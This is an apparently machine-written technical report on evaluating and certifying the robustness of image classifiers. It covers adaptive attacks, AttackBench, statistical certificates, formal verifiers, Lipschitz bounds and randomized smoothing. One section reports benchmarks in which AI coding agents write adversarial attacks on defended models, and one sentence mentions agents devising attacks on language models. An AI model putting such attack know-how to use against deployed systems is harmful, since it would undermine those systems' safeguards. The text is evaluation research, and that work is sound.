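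AutoAttack is a static attack, so developers may design defences that resist it better than they resist other attacks, perhaps unintentionally. RobustBench therefore invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and lists the lowest accuracy found by any attack beside the accuracy under AutoAttack. The two figures differ for 16 of the 99 entries, but by at most 0.13 percentage points for 11 of those, which is evidence in AutoAttack's favour.

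Three of the larger gaps occur where developers added something to an existing robust network. MeanSparse adds an operation that removes small variations in the trained network's internal features, and Stable Neural ODE adds a block that is supposed to pull disturbed inputs back to a stable point.

| Entry | Original network | With the addition, under AutoAttack | With the addition, lowest known |
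|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each addition raised the network's score under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that addition brought the score below that of the network without it. The first MeanSparse entry would have led the RobustBench leaderboard by a point and a half. RobustBench's automatic warning for entries on which AutoAttack may be unreliable did not flag it.

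The close agreement in other rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because the leaderboard doesn't show how hard anyone tried to break each entry. If nobody has written an adaptive attack for an entry, its two numbers are the same by default. This probably matters little for ordinary adversarially trained networks, which make up most of the board. A certification body would have more reason to worry about a new defence, since AutoAttack has been least reliable on unusual designs.

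### One attack in two libraries

The result depends on who programmed the attack, even when evaluators agree on which attack to use. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to measure the quality of attacks rather than of models. They ran 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

AttackBench gives every attack the same query budget. A wrapper around the network counts each forward pass, which produces a prediction, and each backward pass, which produces a gradient. Without this limit, an attack that restarts ten times from different points would look better than one that starts once, even if its method were no better. AttackBench also keeps the best adversarial example that an attack finds within the budget, whereas many libraries return the result of the last step.

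Each run gives a curve of robust accuracy against the perturbation budget ε. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and falls as ε grows, and it falls faster under a stronger attack. AttackBench combines the results of all attacks on a given network into a "lower envelope", the lowest accuracy that any of them achieved at each budget. An attack's local optimality depends on the area between its curve and the envelope, scaled so that 1 means the two are indistinguishable. AttackBench ranks attacks by global optimality, which is the average of an attack's local optimality over all networks.

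Suppose a network classifies 90% of unaltered images correctly. As the budget grows to 8/255, accuracy falls in a straight line to 10% on the envelope and to 50% under attack X. The area lost under X's curve is half the area lost under the envelope, so X gets 0.5 if the score is the ratio of the two. An evaluator who used only X would report 50% robust accuracy at 8/255 for a network that other known attacks reduce to 10%.

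A single success rate would hide much of this, because an attack can do well at one budget and badly at another. Cinà and colleagues found that only a few attacks stayed close to the envelope throughout, including APGD, a self-tuning version of PGD also used in AutoAttack. Some fast attacks did much worse on the more complex models.

The most worrying result is that different implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% optimality in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. They also found that some attacks crashed under certain conditions. Optimality scores can't be converted directly into robust accuracies, but two laboratories could both report testing with APGD and reach very different conclusions about the same model. A certificate would need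 to name the library, version and settings, and preferably include the result of running the same code on a model with known weaknesses.

AttackBench has limits as a reference point for certification. The envelope contains only the attacks in the benchmark, so a new attack can lower it and reduce the scores of all the others. The benchmark runs the same attacks on every network, so it doesn't show what an attacker could do by studying one defence closely. Its query budget is meant to make comparisons between attacks fair, and real attackers aren't bound by it. Athalye and colleagues argue that a model has not become more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

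### Can software write the adaptive attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". If that were still true, every certificate for an unusual defence would depend on how skilled and patient its evaluator was.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents, meaning language models that can write code, run it and try again, could attack defended models. The agent receives a defence's source code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within that budget to fool the defended model. It succeeds if the model's accuracy falls below half its accuracy on unaltered images.

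The benchmark contains 51 real defences and 24 exercises. To find the real defences, the researchers searched 612,495 papers for defences with public code and kept the implementations they could still run. The exercises come from a self-study course that had rewritten published defences in cleaner form. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Differences between individual models showed up mostly on the real defences. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75%, but on real defences they managed 30% and 13%.

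The gap seems to have more to do with messy code than with robustness. In the preprint of the same work, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) recorded how far their best agent at the time, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got in attacking each of the 51 real defences. It made 31 defences produce predictions in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13, and a many-step attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the software library TensorFlow. When agents got as far as running a many-step attack, the main obstacle was hidden gradients, which they never found a way around.

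An agent's failure to break a defence is therefore very weak evidence for a certificate, since the developer might only have written confusing code. A success is stronger evidence against the defence, but the researchers caution that they may have run some defences with poor settings, so breaking one of these copies doesn't prove that the original can be broken.

These scores date from mid-2025, and the agents available now are much more capable. There don't seem to be any published scores for the 2026 models on this benchmark, but related work suggests they would do much better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help devised attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones, though the targets were language models rather than image classifiers. Even in 2025, the attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. At those prices, a certification body or an attacker could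 rerun an agent against every certified model each time a better agent comes out.

### Attacks shared by a family of defences

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker can adapt to a deployed model's defence without seeing it. They studied purifiers, which try to clean an image before it reaches the classifier. Some purifiers blur or compress the image. Others use a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step.

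The researchers wrote one attack against a single, fairly light diffusion purifier and tested the resulting images, unchanged, on eight others. They used 500 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual size. For comparison, they also ran ordinary PGD against the classifier alone.

| Target | Success rate of ordinary PGD | Success rate of the attack on the other purifier |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% |
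| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% |
| Average, all eight purifiers and no purifier | 25.7% | 80.4% |

The averages include an undefended classifier, which ordinary PGD always defeats. For the eight purifiers alone, the averages are about 16% and 79%. An evaluator who tried only ordinary PGD would have thought DiffPure was excellent, since it misclassified 4.8% of images with no attack.

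Every purifier was tested with the same classifier, and the attacker had a copy of it. Owners who also keep their classifier secret might be safer than these figures suggest. Wang and colleagues reply that sharing the classifier can't be the whole explanation, because attacks prepared on a simple blurring filter rarely worked against the diffusion purifiers. They succeeded against DiffPure, for example, 7.4% of the time.

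The result is far more reassuring for adversarially trained classifiers. Attacks prepared on one succeeded against another in only 5.8% of cases on average, compared with 14% to 42% when the attacker had access to the target. Wang and colleagues expect transfer to become a problem for these classifiers too as attacks improve, but their evidence for that is much weaker.

RobustBench has an example of the same effect. Stable Neural ODE's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when it was attacked with adversarial examples prepared on the network its developers had started from. A certification body would therefore have to watch for attacks on related models as well as on the product itself. A successful attack on any public purifier could be a reason to retest every certified purifier, including those whose design is secret.

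### Can statistics rescue a test-based certificate?

Statistics can limit the error from testing only a sample of images, for attack success rates as well as for ordinary error rates. In *PROSAC*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose a certificate based on a hypothesis test. They hope it will help companies comply with laws such as the EU's AI Act.

A model's adversarial risk is the chance that it classifies a new image correctly but misclassifies it after a particular attack. The attacker can choose the attack's settings, such as the number and size of its steps, so the certificate concerns the highest risk that any of the listed settings produces. The certifier chooses in advance the largest acceptable risk, α, and the largest acceptable chance, ζ, of passing a model whose true risk is above α. A model that passes is called (α, ζ)-safe.

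The test starts by assuming that the model is unsafe, meaning that its risk exceeds α for at least one setting. The evaluator attacks n new images with each setting and calculates a p-value, an upper bound on the probability of seeing so few successful attacks if the risk were above α. To reject the assumption, the evaluator needs good evidence about every setting, so the model passes if the largest p-value is at most ζ. Running every combination of settings can take too long, so Feng and colleagues use a search algorithm that concentrates on the combinations that look most dangerous, and they tighten the threshold slightly to allow for the algorithm's errors.

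A simplified version of the test uses Hoeffding's inequality. If the attack succeeds on a share r̂ of the images, and r̂ is below α, then

p = exp(−2n(α − r̂)²).

Feng and colleagues set α to 0.10 and ζ to 0.05, and used 1,000 ImageNet images. If an attack succeeds on 80 of them, r̂ is 0.08 and p is exp(−0.8), or about 0.45. The model fails the test even though its measured risk is below the limit of 0.10, because a result that close to the limit on only 1,000 images doesn't rule out a true risk above it. If the attack succeeds on 60, p is exp(−3.2), or about 0.04, which is below ζ, so the model passes.

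PROSAC itself uses a sharper test. It takes the smaller of two values,

exp(−n × h(r̂, α)) and e × Pr(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈n × r̂⌉),

where h(a, b) = a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − b)), Bin(n, α) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability α, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Hoeffding's inequality has to work for any risk, including 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample. PROSAC's formula takes account of the fact that they vary much less around 10%.

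| Successful attacks out of 1,000 | p, simplified test | p, PROSAC's test |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.04 | 0.00001 |
| 80 | 0.45 | 0.048 |
| 90 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

A model with 80 successful attacks against it thus fails one test and narrowly passes another. Both tests are valid because they keep the chance of passing an unsafe model within 5%, but the certifier has to choose one before seeing the results.

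ζ describes how often the procedure passes an unsafe model, not the probability that a particular certified model is unsafe. If a developer submits twenty models that are all slightly over the limit, up to one can be expected to pass. The definition of risk also leaves out images that the model misclassifies without any attack, so a model that was always wrong would have no adversarial risk and would pass. A certificate of this kind therefore needs a separate requirement for accuracy on unattacked images.

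Unlike those two problems, the dependence on the attack has no simple solution. The guarantee covers the attack, norm, budget and other settings that the certifier listed. A certifier could extend it to a collection of attacks by counting an image as defeated if any of them succeeds. But the p-value would still describe only how well the test images represent new images under those attacks, and an attack outside the collection could have any success rate.

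Thermometer encoding shows how large the error could have been. Its developers' attack left 80% of images correctly classified, so the measured risk was at most 20%. If a certifier had set the risk limit α to 0.25 and obtained the same result on 1,000 new images, the simplified test would have given a p-value of at most exp(−5), or about 0.007, and the model would have passed comfortably. Athalye and colleagues' attack left 30% of images correctly classified. The network must have classified at least 80% correctly before any attack, so its risk under this second attack was at least 50%, twice the certified limit. Testing a million images with the original attack would have lowered the p-value without correcting the error.

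## What does a mathematical robustness certificate prove?

A robustness certificate covers every input in a region around one example, regardless of which attack produced the input, while PROSAC's statistical certificate covers only the attacks that the certifier listed.

### The guarantee

Write f(x) for the class that a model gives to an input x. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call the model ε-robust at x if

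for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

The bars stand for the size of the change, measured in whichever norm the threat model uses. A proof for one norm doesn't automatically hold for another.

Provers usually work with the model's class scores. The margin is the score of the class predicted at x minus the highest score of any other class. The prediction can change only where the margin falls to zero, so a prover has to show that the smallest margin anywhere in the region is above zero. An attack such as PGD tries inputs and keeps the lowest margin it finds, which is an upper bound on the true minimum and may be well above it. A prover calculates a lower bound, a number that the margin can't fall under anywhere in the region. If that bound is positive, no attack within the budget can succeed.

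A verifier takes the model, the input and the budget, and returns "robust", "not robust" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "robust" wrongly, and complete if it never misses a case that is robust. Either property is trivial to get alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but certifies nothing, which Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, calls vacuous. A program that runs an attack and returns "robust" whenever the attack fails is complete, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World*, because it can't find an adversarial example where none exists. An evaluator who passes a model after a failed attack is using this kind of complete but unsound verifier.

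A model can also be robust even if no one can prove it, as may be true of Melis and colleagues' first network. Conversely, a model that is easy to certify may not be robust. Brau and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, for which a simple formula gives the exact distance from an input to the nearest one in another class, but that distance may be tiny.

### Interval bounds by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two classes, and the input x = (0.5, 0.2). The class scores are

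h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. At x the scores are 0.3 and 0.7, so class 2 wins with a margin h2 − h1 of 0.4.

Interval bound propagation sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Melis and colleagues give the rule for a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant. The centre of each output range is the layer's ordinary output at the centres of the input ranges. Its half-width is the sum of the input half-widths, each multiplied by the size of its weight, ignoring the sign. The prover then applies ReLU to both ends of the range. All the weights here are 1 or −1, so an ℓ∞ budget of ε gives x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 a half-width of 2ε each. With ε = 0.15:

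| Quantity | Value at x | Range |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| x2 | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.35 |
| h1 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.6 |
| h2 | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| h2 − h1 | 0.4 | −0.2 to 1.0 |

The lower end of the margin's range is negative, so the prover can't certify x at this budget. For a budget of ε, the lower end is (0.7 − 2ε) − (0.3 + 2ε) = 0.4 − 4ε, which is positive only when ε is below 0.1.

But x is robust at 0.15. An attacker has to raise x1 to 0.65 to push h1 up to 0.6, and lower x1 to 0.35 to push h2 down to 0.4. No single input can do both, but the intervals allow the combination because they bound h1 and h2 separately, without accounting for their shared inputs.

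As long as x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 are both positive, the margin is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2. Changing x1 therefore doesn't help the attacker, who has to reduce x2 from 0.2 to zero. If x1 − x2 becomes negative, h1 is zero and the margin equals h2, which stays at 0.3 or more for budgets up to 0.2. The true radius is therefore 0.2, twice the radius proved with intervals. In a deep network, the slack in each layer's bounds widens the ranges that enter the next layer.

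Better provers use linear bound propagation, which tracks formulas instead of ranges. For budgets up to 0.15, x1 − x2 can't be negative, so the ReLU in h1 passes its input through unchanged and the prover finds the exact margin, 2 × x2. For larger budgets, that ReLU is "unstable", meaning that some inputs in the region switch it on and others switch it off. Its graph over the region then has a bend, so the prover replaces the graph with a straight line that never lies below it. The lower bound on the margin becomes 0.55 − 3ε, which certifies budgets up to about 0.183.

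### Complete search

Branch and bound closes the remaining gap. At ε = 0.19, the straight-line bound is −0.02, so the prover splits the problem into two cases. If x1 − x2 is zero or more, the margin is 2 × x2, which is at least 0.02. If x1 − x2 is negative, the margin is h2, which is at least 0.32. The margin is positive in both cases, so x is robust at 0.19. At ε = 0.21, the search finds the input (0.5, −0.01), whose scores are 0.51 and 0.49, and the verifier can return "not robust" with this input as a counterexample.

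Thirty unstable ReLUs have more than a billion on/off combinations. Branch and bound avoids checking most of them because it stops splitting a branch once a quickly computed bound settles it.

Integer programming expresses each on-or-off choice as a variable a that must be 0 or 1. Suppose the number z entering an unstable ReLU lies between l, which is negative, and u, which is positive. Four constraints fix the output h:

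h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u × a, h ≤ z − l × (1 − a).

If a is 1, the constraints force h to equal z, and if a is 0, they force h to be zero. A general-purpose solver can then look for the smallest margin. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers instead assume that certain ReLUs are on and others off, then check whether any input within the budget fits those assumptions and changes the prediction. If none does, some solvers record the combination that caused the contradiction so that they don't try it again. Szász and colleagues warn that solvers of both kinds may contain shortcuts that break soundness.

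None of these methods can be relied on to be fast for every network. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that complete verification of ReLU networks, which means deciding whether an adversarial example exists within the budget, is NP-complete. This problem is in NP because a "yes" is easy to check by running the network on the example. It is among the hardest problems in NP because every other problem in the class can be translated into a question about some ReLU network. An algorithm that answered all such questions in time bounded by a fixed power of the network's size would prove that P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has ruled out.

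The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that any particular network is slow to verify, and developers can train networks to be easy to verify. It also doesn't limit incomplete provers, and computing interval bounds takes only about as much computation as running the network twice. But the theorem does make "robust" harder to check than "not robust". Nobody knows how to write, for every network, a proof of robustness that is as short and easy to check as an adversarial example. A complete verifier may have closed many thousands of branches before it answers "robust", and a certification body has to either trust the program or recheck every branch.

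### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly contest called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest round, which had 13 entries. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The organisers ran all the verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. Verifiers earned ten points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best verifier on each of 24 sets of problems scored 100.

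| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%. It had also won the year before, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The newcomer is Vibecheck, which two people at Stony Brook University made in two months using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

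A developer shouldn't expect to settle 94% of the questions about a new product, because many of the contest's networks are small. A well-known set about aircraft collision avoidance uses networks with 13,000 parameters, and the vision transformers have fewer than 80,000. The largest image classifier has 138 million, but the contest posed only 18 problems about it, and some of those let the attacker change only one pixel. Many of the contest's problems were also easy enough for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then tries linear bounds once, without branching. It settled 1,551 problems, nearly half.

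The last column of the table is also weaker evidence than it looks. The organisers don't know the right answer to most problems in advance. If two tools disagree, they accept the result of the one that found a counterexample, provided that the counterexample is valid. Vibecheck's zero therefore means that no tool in the contest refuted any of its 1,947 proofs. As with any failed attack, failing to find an error doesn't show that there is none, and this matters more than usual for a program that an AI wrote quickly. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a long-term goal, that tools output their proofs. A small separate program could then check each proof, as happened with Claude's proofs about software libraries.

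### Lipschitz bounds

Developers can also avoid the search by building networks whose margins are easy to bound. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L × d. If L is such a constant for the margin, the prediction at x is safe whenever

margin > L × ε.

The ordinary prediction already produces the margin, and the developer calculates L only once. Murray says the check takes milliseconds per input, and he ran his own version on a test set of 500,000 inputs.

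The developer can obtain L by multiplying the constants of the layers. In the ℓ2 norm, the constant of a layer of weights is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a change to its input. ReLU never stretches a change, so its constant is 1. In the two-input network, the first layer stretches every change by √2, and subtracting h1 from h2 stretches it by at most another √2, so L is 2. The margin of 0.4 therefore exceeds 2 × ε for every ℓ2 budget ε below 0.2. The nearest input with zero margin is (0.5, 0), which is 0.2 away, so this certificate can't be improved.

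It works this well because the layer stretches all directions equally. A typical layer stretches some directions far more than others, and multiplying the layers' constants treats a change as if every layer stretched it by the maximum. The constant also has to hold everywhere, so a steep slope far from x makes the certificate at x smaller. Lipschitz certification is therefore sound but incomplete, and often too loose to be useful for a network that wasn't designed for it.

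Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a large margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. A network built to have a small Lipschitz constant had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. A confident prediction is therefore not evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is also known.

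Most such networks aim for a constant of 1. Their designers use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a layer's input without stretching it, and then train the network to produce large margins. Keeping the matrices orthogonal used to take so much computation that most of these networks had at most 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the matrices with less computation during training and replaces the usual convolutions with simple shifts of the image's features, which don't stretch anything either. Its largest network has two billion parameters. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its usual form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

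Because a certified radius takes little computation, a face-recognition gate with a known L could calculate one for every picture and call a guard when the radius is too small. A complete verifier would be too slow for this, because it sometimes needs a quarter of an hour per picture.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, even one whose internals are inaccessible. The certifier makes many copies of the input and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy. The base classifier then labels each noisy copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

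Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability for the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's prediction can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve. If pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.33 and −2.33. With σ = 0.5, r is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

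Brau and colleagues show that this is a Lipschitz bound in another form. Moving the input by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, which can change Φ⁻¹ of any label's probability by at most d/σ, whatever the base classifier. In the example, the winner's value must fall by 2.33 and the runner-up's must rise by 2.33 before they meet, which takes a move of at least 2.33 × 0.5, again 1.16.

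Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so certifiers estimate it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies to pick the likely top class and 10,000 more to find a lower limit for pA, with a 0.1% chance that the limit is too high. The certifier assumes that all the other predictions go to a single class, which makes the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(lower limit). If the limit is below one half, the classifier abstains.

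Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 copies get the same label. A standard calculation gives a lower limit of about 0.987 for pA, which reduces the radius from 1.16 to about 1.1. Even a unanimous vote proves only that pA is at least 0.9993, because 0.9993 multiplied by itself 10,000 times is about 0.001. With σ = 0.5, no image can have a certified radius above 1.60, and using ten times as many copies raises this maximum only to 1.91. More noise would raise it further, but the base classifier would have to recognise noisier pictures.

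The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier is as easy to fool as before, so a company that certifies the smoothed classifier but ships the base classifier to save time has no guarantee. The smoothed classifier needs a lot of computation, since each certificate in this set-up takes 10,100 runs of the network. Cullen and colleagues are less concerned about this because the runs can take place in parallel.

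The guarantee also holds only with high probability. If each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, up to ten false ones could be expected among 10,000 images. A better attack within the radius can't raise that chance, because it comes only from the certifier's random draws. In this respect a certificate is much better than a robustness score, whose error has no known limit.

### What current networks achieve

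For ℓ∞ budgets, the best results come from networks trained to be provably robust and then checked with a complete verifier. A leading training method, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted average of a lower bound on the worst-case loss, found with PGD, and an upper bound, computed with intervals. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, find it somewhat surprising that interval bounds train the best networks despite being so loose. Giving more weight to the interval bound generally raises certified accuracy and lowers accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy).

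| Images | Method | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MTL-IBP | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | MTL-IBP | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| Tiny ImageNet | MTL-IBP | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
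| ImageNet | LipNeXt | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Ladner and colleagues report the MTL-IBP figures, and Hu and colleagues report those for LipNeXt. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images.

The LipNeXt rows look much better partly because the budgets are much smaller. An ℓ2 budget of 36/255 lets an attacker change one colour value by 36 steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about two-thirds of a step each. The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by eight steps, which is about twelve times as large a change when measured in ℓ2.

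At 8/255, the verifier ran out of time on only 1.34% of the test images, so the network's true robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%. The leader on RobustBench scores 73.71% under attack at the same budget, though without a proof. That is higher than the certified network's accuracy on unattacked images. Getting a proof at this budget means giving up about 36 points of clean accuracy, and probably a good deal of real robustness, unless somebody finds an attack that sharply lowers the leader's score. For most uses, the leader is still the better choice.

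The trade-off is milder at smaller perturbation budgets, but the proofs can be harder to finish. Ladner and colleagues list two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, one wider than the other, and set a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image for the verifier.

| Network | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wider | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

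The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wider network may be more robust. A faster verifier could reverse the ranking without any change to either network, much as a better attack can reorder models by robust accuracy. But a better verifier can only raise a certified figure, so a certificate that stated 60.28% would stay true.

Progress in certified accuracy has been uneven. Hu and colleagues raised it on ImageNet from 14.2% to 22.4% at an ℓ2 budget of 1, mainly by using far larger networks. Brau and colleagues cite an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so the amount of data needed for further gains soon becomes very large. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues found only marginal gains since the original interval-bound training method of 2018. When they tuned the older methods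 properly, much of the apparent advantage of newer ones disappeared.

Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly choose their training settings based on test-set results. Each certificate remains valid, but the percentage is too high as a prediction for new images. When they chose the settings using separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were always worse. Hoeffding's inequality can't correct for this because it requires test images that had no influence on the model, so a certification body would need its own secret test set.

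It would also need a lot of computing time. Checking Kaulen and colleagues' selected MTL-IBP networks for the 2/255 budget took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours, and the same networks still ranked highest. The shorter limit is good enough for comparing training methods, but a developer whose certificate depends on reaching a fixed percentage would want the longer one.

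## Does certified robustness carry over to attacks outside the certificate?

A new attack within the threat model will fail on every input that a sound prover has certified. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) shows the value of this guarantee against attackers who can repaint a small square of an image however they like, for example with a sticker. Local Gradient Smoothing, a published defence against such patches, kept 78% accuracy on ImageNet against a standard attack with a patch of 42 by 42 pixels. When Chiang and colleagues adapted the attack to the defence, accuracy fell to 14%. They then built a defence that provably withstands any attack on the images it certifies, as long as the attacker changes only a square of the stated size.

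A certificate's proof does not apply to attacks outside its threat model, such as using a larger patch or rotating the whole image. The model may still resist such an attack because the altered image happens to fall inside the certified region, which can be checked geometrically. The training that made the model certifiable may also have made it more robust in other ways, but this has to be measured experimentally.

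### Converting between norms

Suppose a prover has certified a picture within an ℓ2 radius r. For every change δ to an input of d numbers,

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d × ‖δ‖∞.

The left-hand inequality holds because squaring the sum of the sizes of the individual changes gives all their squares plus some products that can't be negative. The right-hand inequality holds because, if no value moves by more than ε, the squares add up to at most d × ε². The certificate therefore covers every ℓ1 change up to r, but ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d.

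A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. Covering the usual test budget of 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 values, so a radius of 1 covers only about 0.66/255, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The certificate still covers an attacker who moves up to 65,025 of the values by one step each, but not one who moves all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on the panda moved every value by 0.007, a change nobody can see. Its ℓ2 length is about 2.7, so a certificate of radius 1 would not have ruled it out.

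The same reasoning gives the conversions for the other norms.

| Certificate with radius r | Covers ℓ1 changes up to | Covers ℓ2 changes up to | Covers ℓ∞ changes up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | r | r/√d | r/d |
| ℓ2 | r | r | r/√d |
| ℓ∞ | r | r | r |

The guarantee in the bottom row is weaker than it looks because ℓ∞ radii are small. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius 8/255 covers ℓ2 changes only up to about 0.03, so it does not cover a change of nine steps (9/255) to a single colour value.

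Cullen and colleagues prove a general version. If a certificate has radius r in the ℓp norm and the attacker works in the ℓq norm, uncovered changes exist as soon as the attacker's budget exceeds

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r.

With p = 2 and q = ∞ the multiplier is 1/√d, and with q = 1 it is 1, as in the table. The theorem shows that there are changes the certificate doesn't cover, but not that any of them fools the model, so it doesn't support their conclusion that an attacker can negate any certificate by switching norms. A network with a certified radius of 0.5 may well withstand every ℓ∞ attack at 8/255.

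### Shifts, blur and brightness

Some changes that a person would barely notice are large in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. If a CIFAR-10 picture that is black on the left and white on the right is shifted one pixel to the right, the 32 pixels along the boundary turn from white to black, so 96 colour values change by the full range. The change has an ℓ∞ size of 1 and an ℓ2 size of √96, or about 9.8. Blurring the original picture by averaging each pixel with its left and right neighbours changes the values beside the boundary by a third, or 85/255. Brightening a picture slightly by raising every value by 0.05 is a change of about 13/255. None of these changes would make a person relabel a photograph, but all of them exceed an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

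Provers can handle some changes outside the original certificate under a different threat model. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes research that treats a rotation as a function of its angle and bounds the angle instead of the pixels. Such a certificate might cover every rotation up to ten degrees, but it needs its own proof, and a model can pass one proof and fail the other. The method also suits colour changes that a few numbers can describe. It is much harder to apply to a mask or a change of weather, which nobody can reduce to a short list of parameters.

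### Patches of other shapes

Chiang and colleagues' patch defence is one of the few certified defences whose developers checked how far its robustness extends beyond the certificate. Their prover uses interval bounds. For each position of the patch, it lets the pixels inside the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and holds the others fixed. A 5×5-pixel patch has 784 positions on a CIFAR-10 image, and the prover certifies the image only if the margin stays positive for all of them.

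A certificate for a square also covers any shape that fits inside it. For shapes that don't fit, Chiang and colleagues computed new certificates for networks they had trained only on squares, using patches with about as many pixels as the squares. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

| Images and patch size | Square (as trained) | Diamond | Parallelogram | Line | Rectangle |
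|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 pixels | 91.6% | 91.6% | 92.3% | 92.5% | not tested |
| MNIST, 16 pixels | 69.4% | 68.1% | 70.2% | 46.7% | 55.4% |
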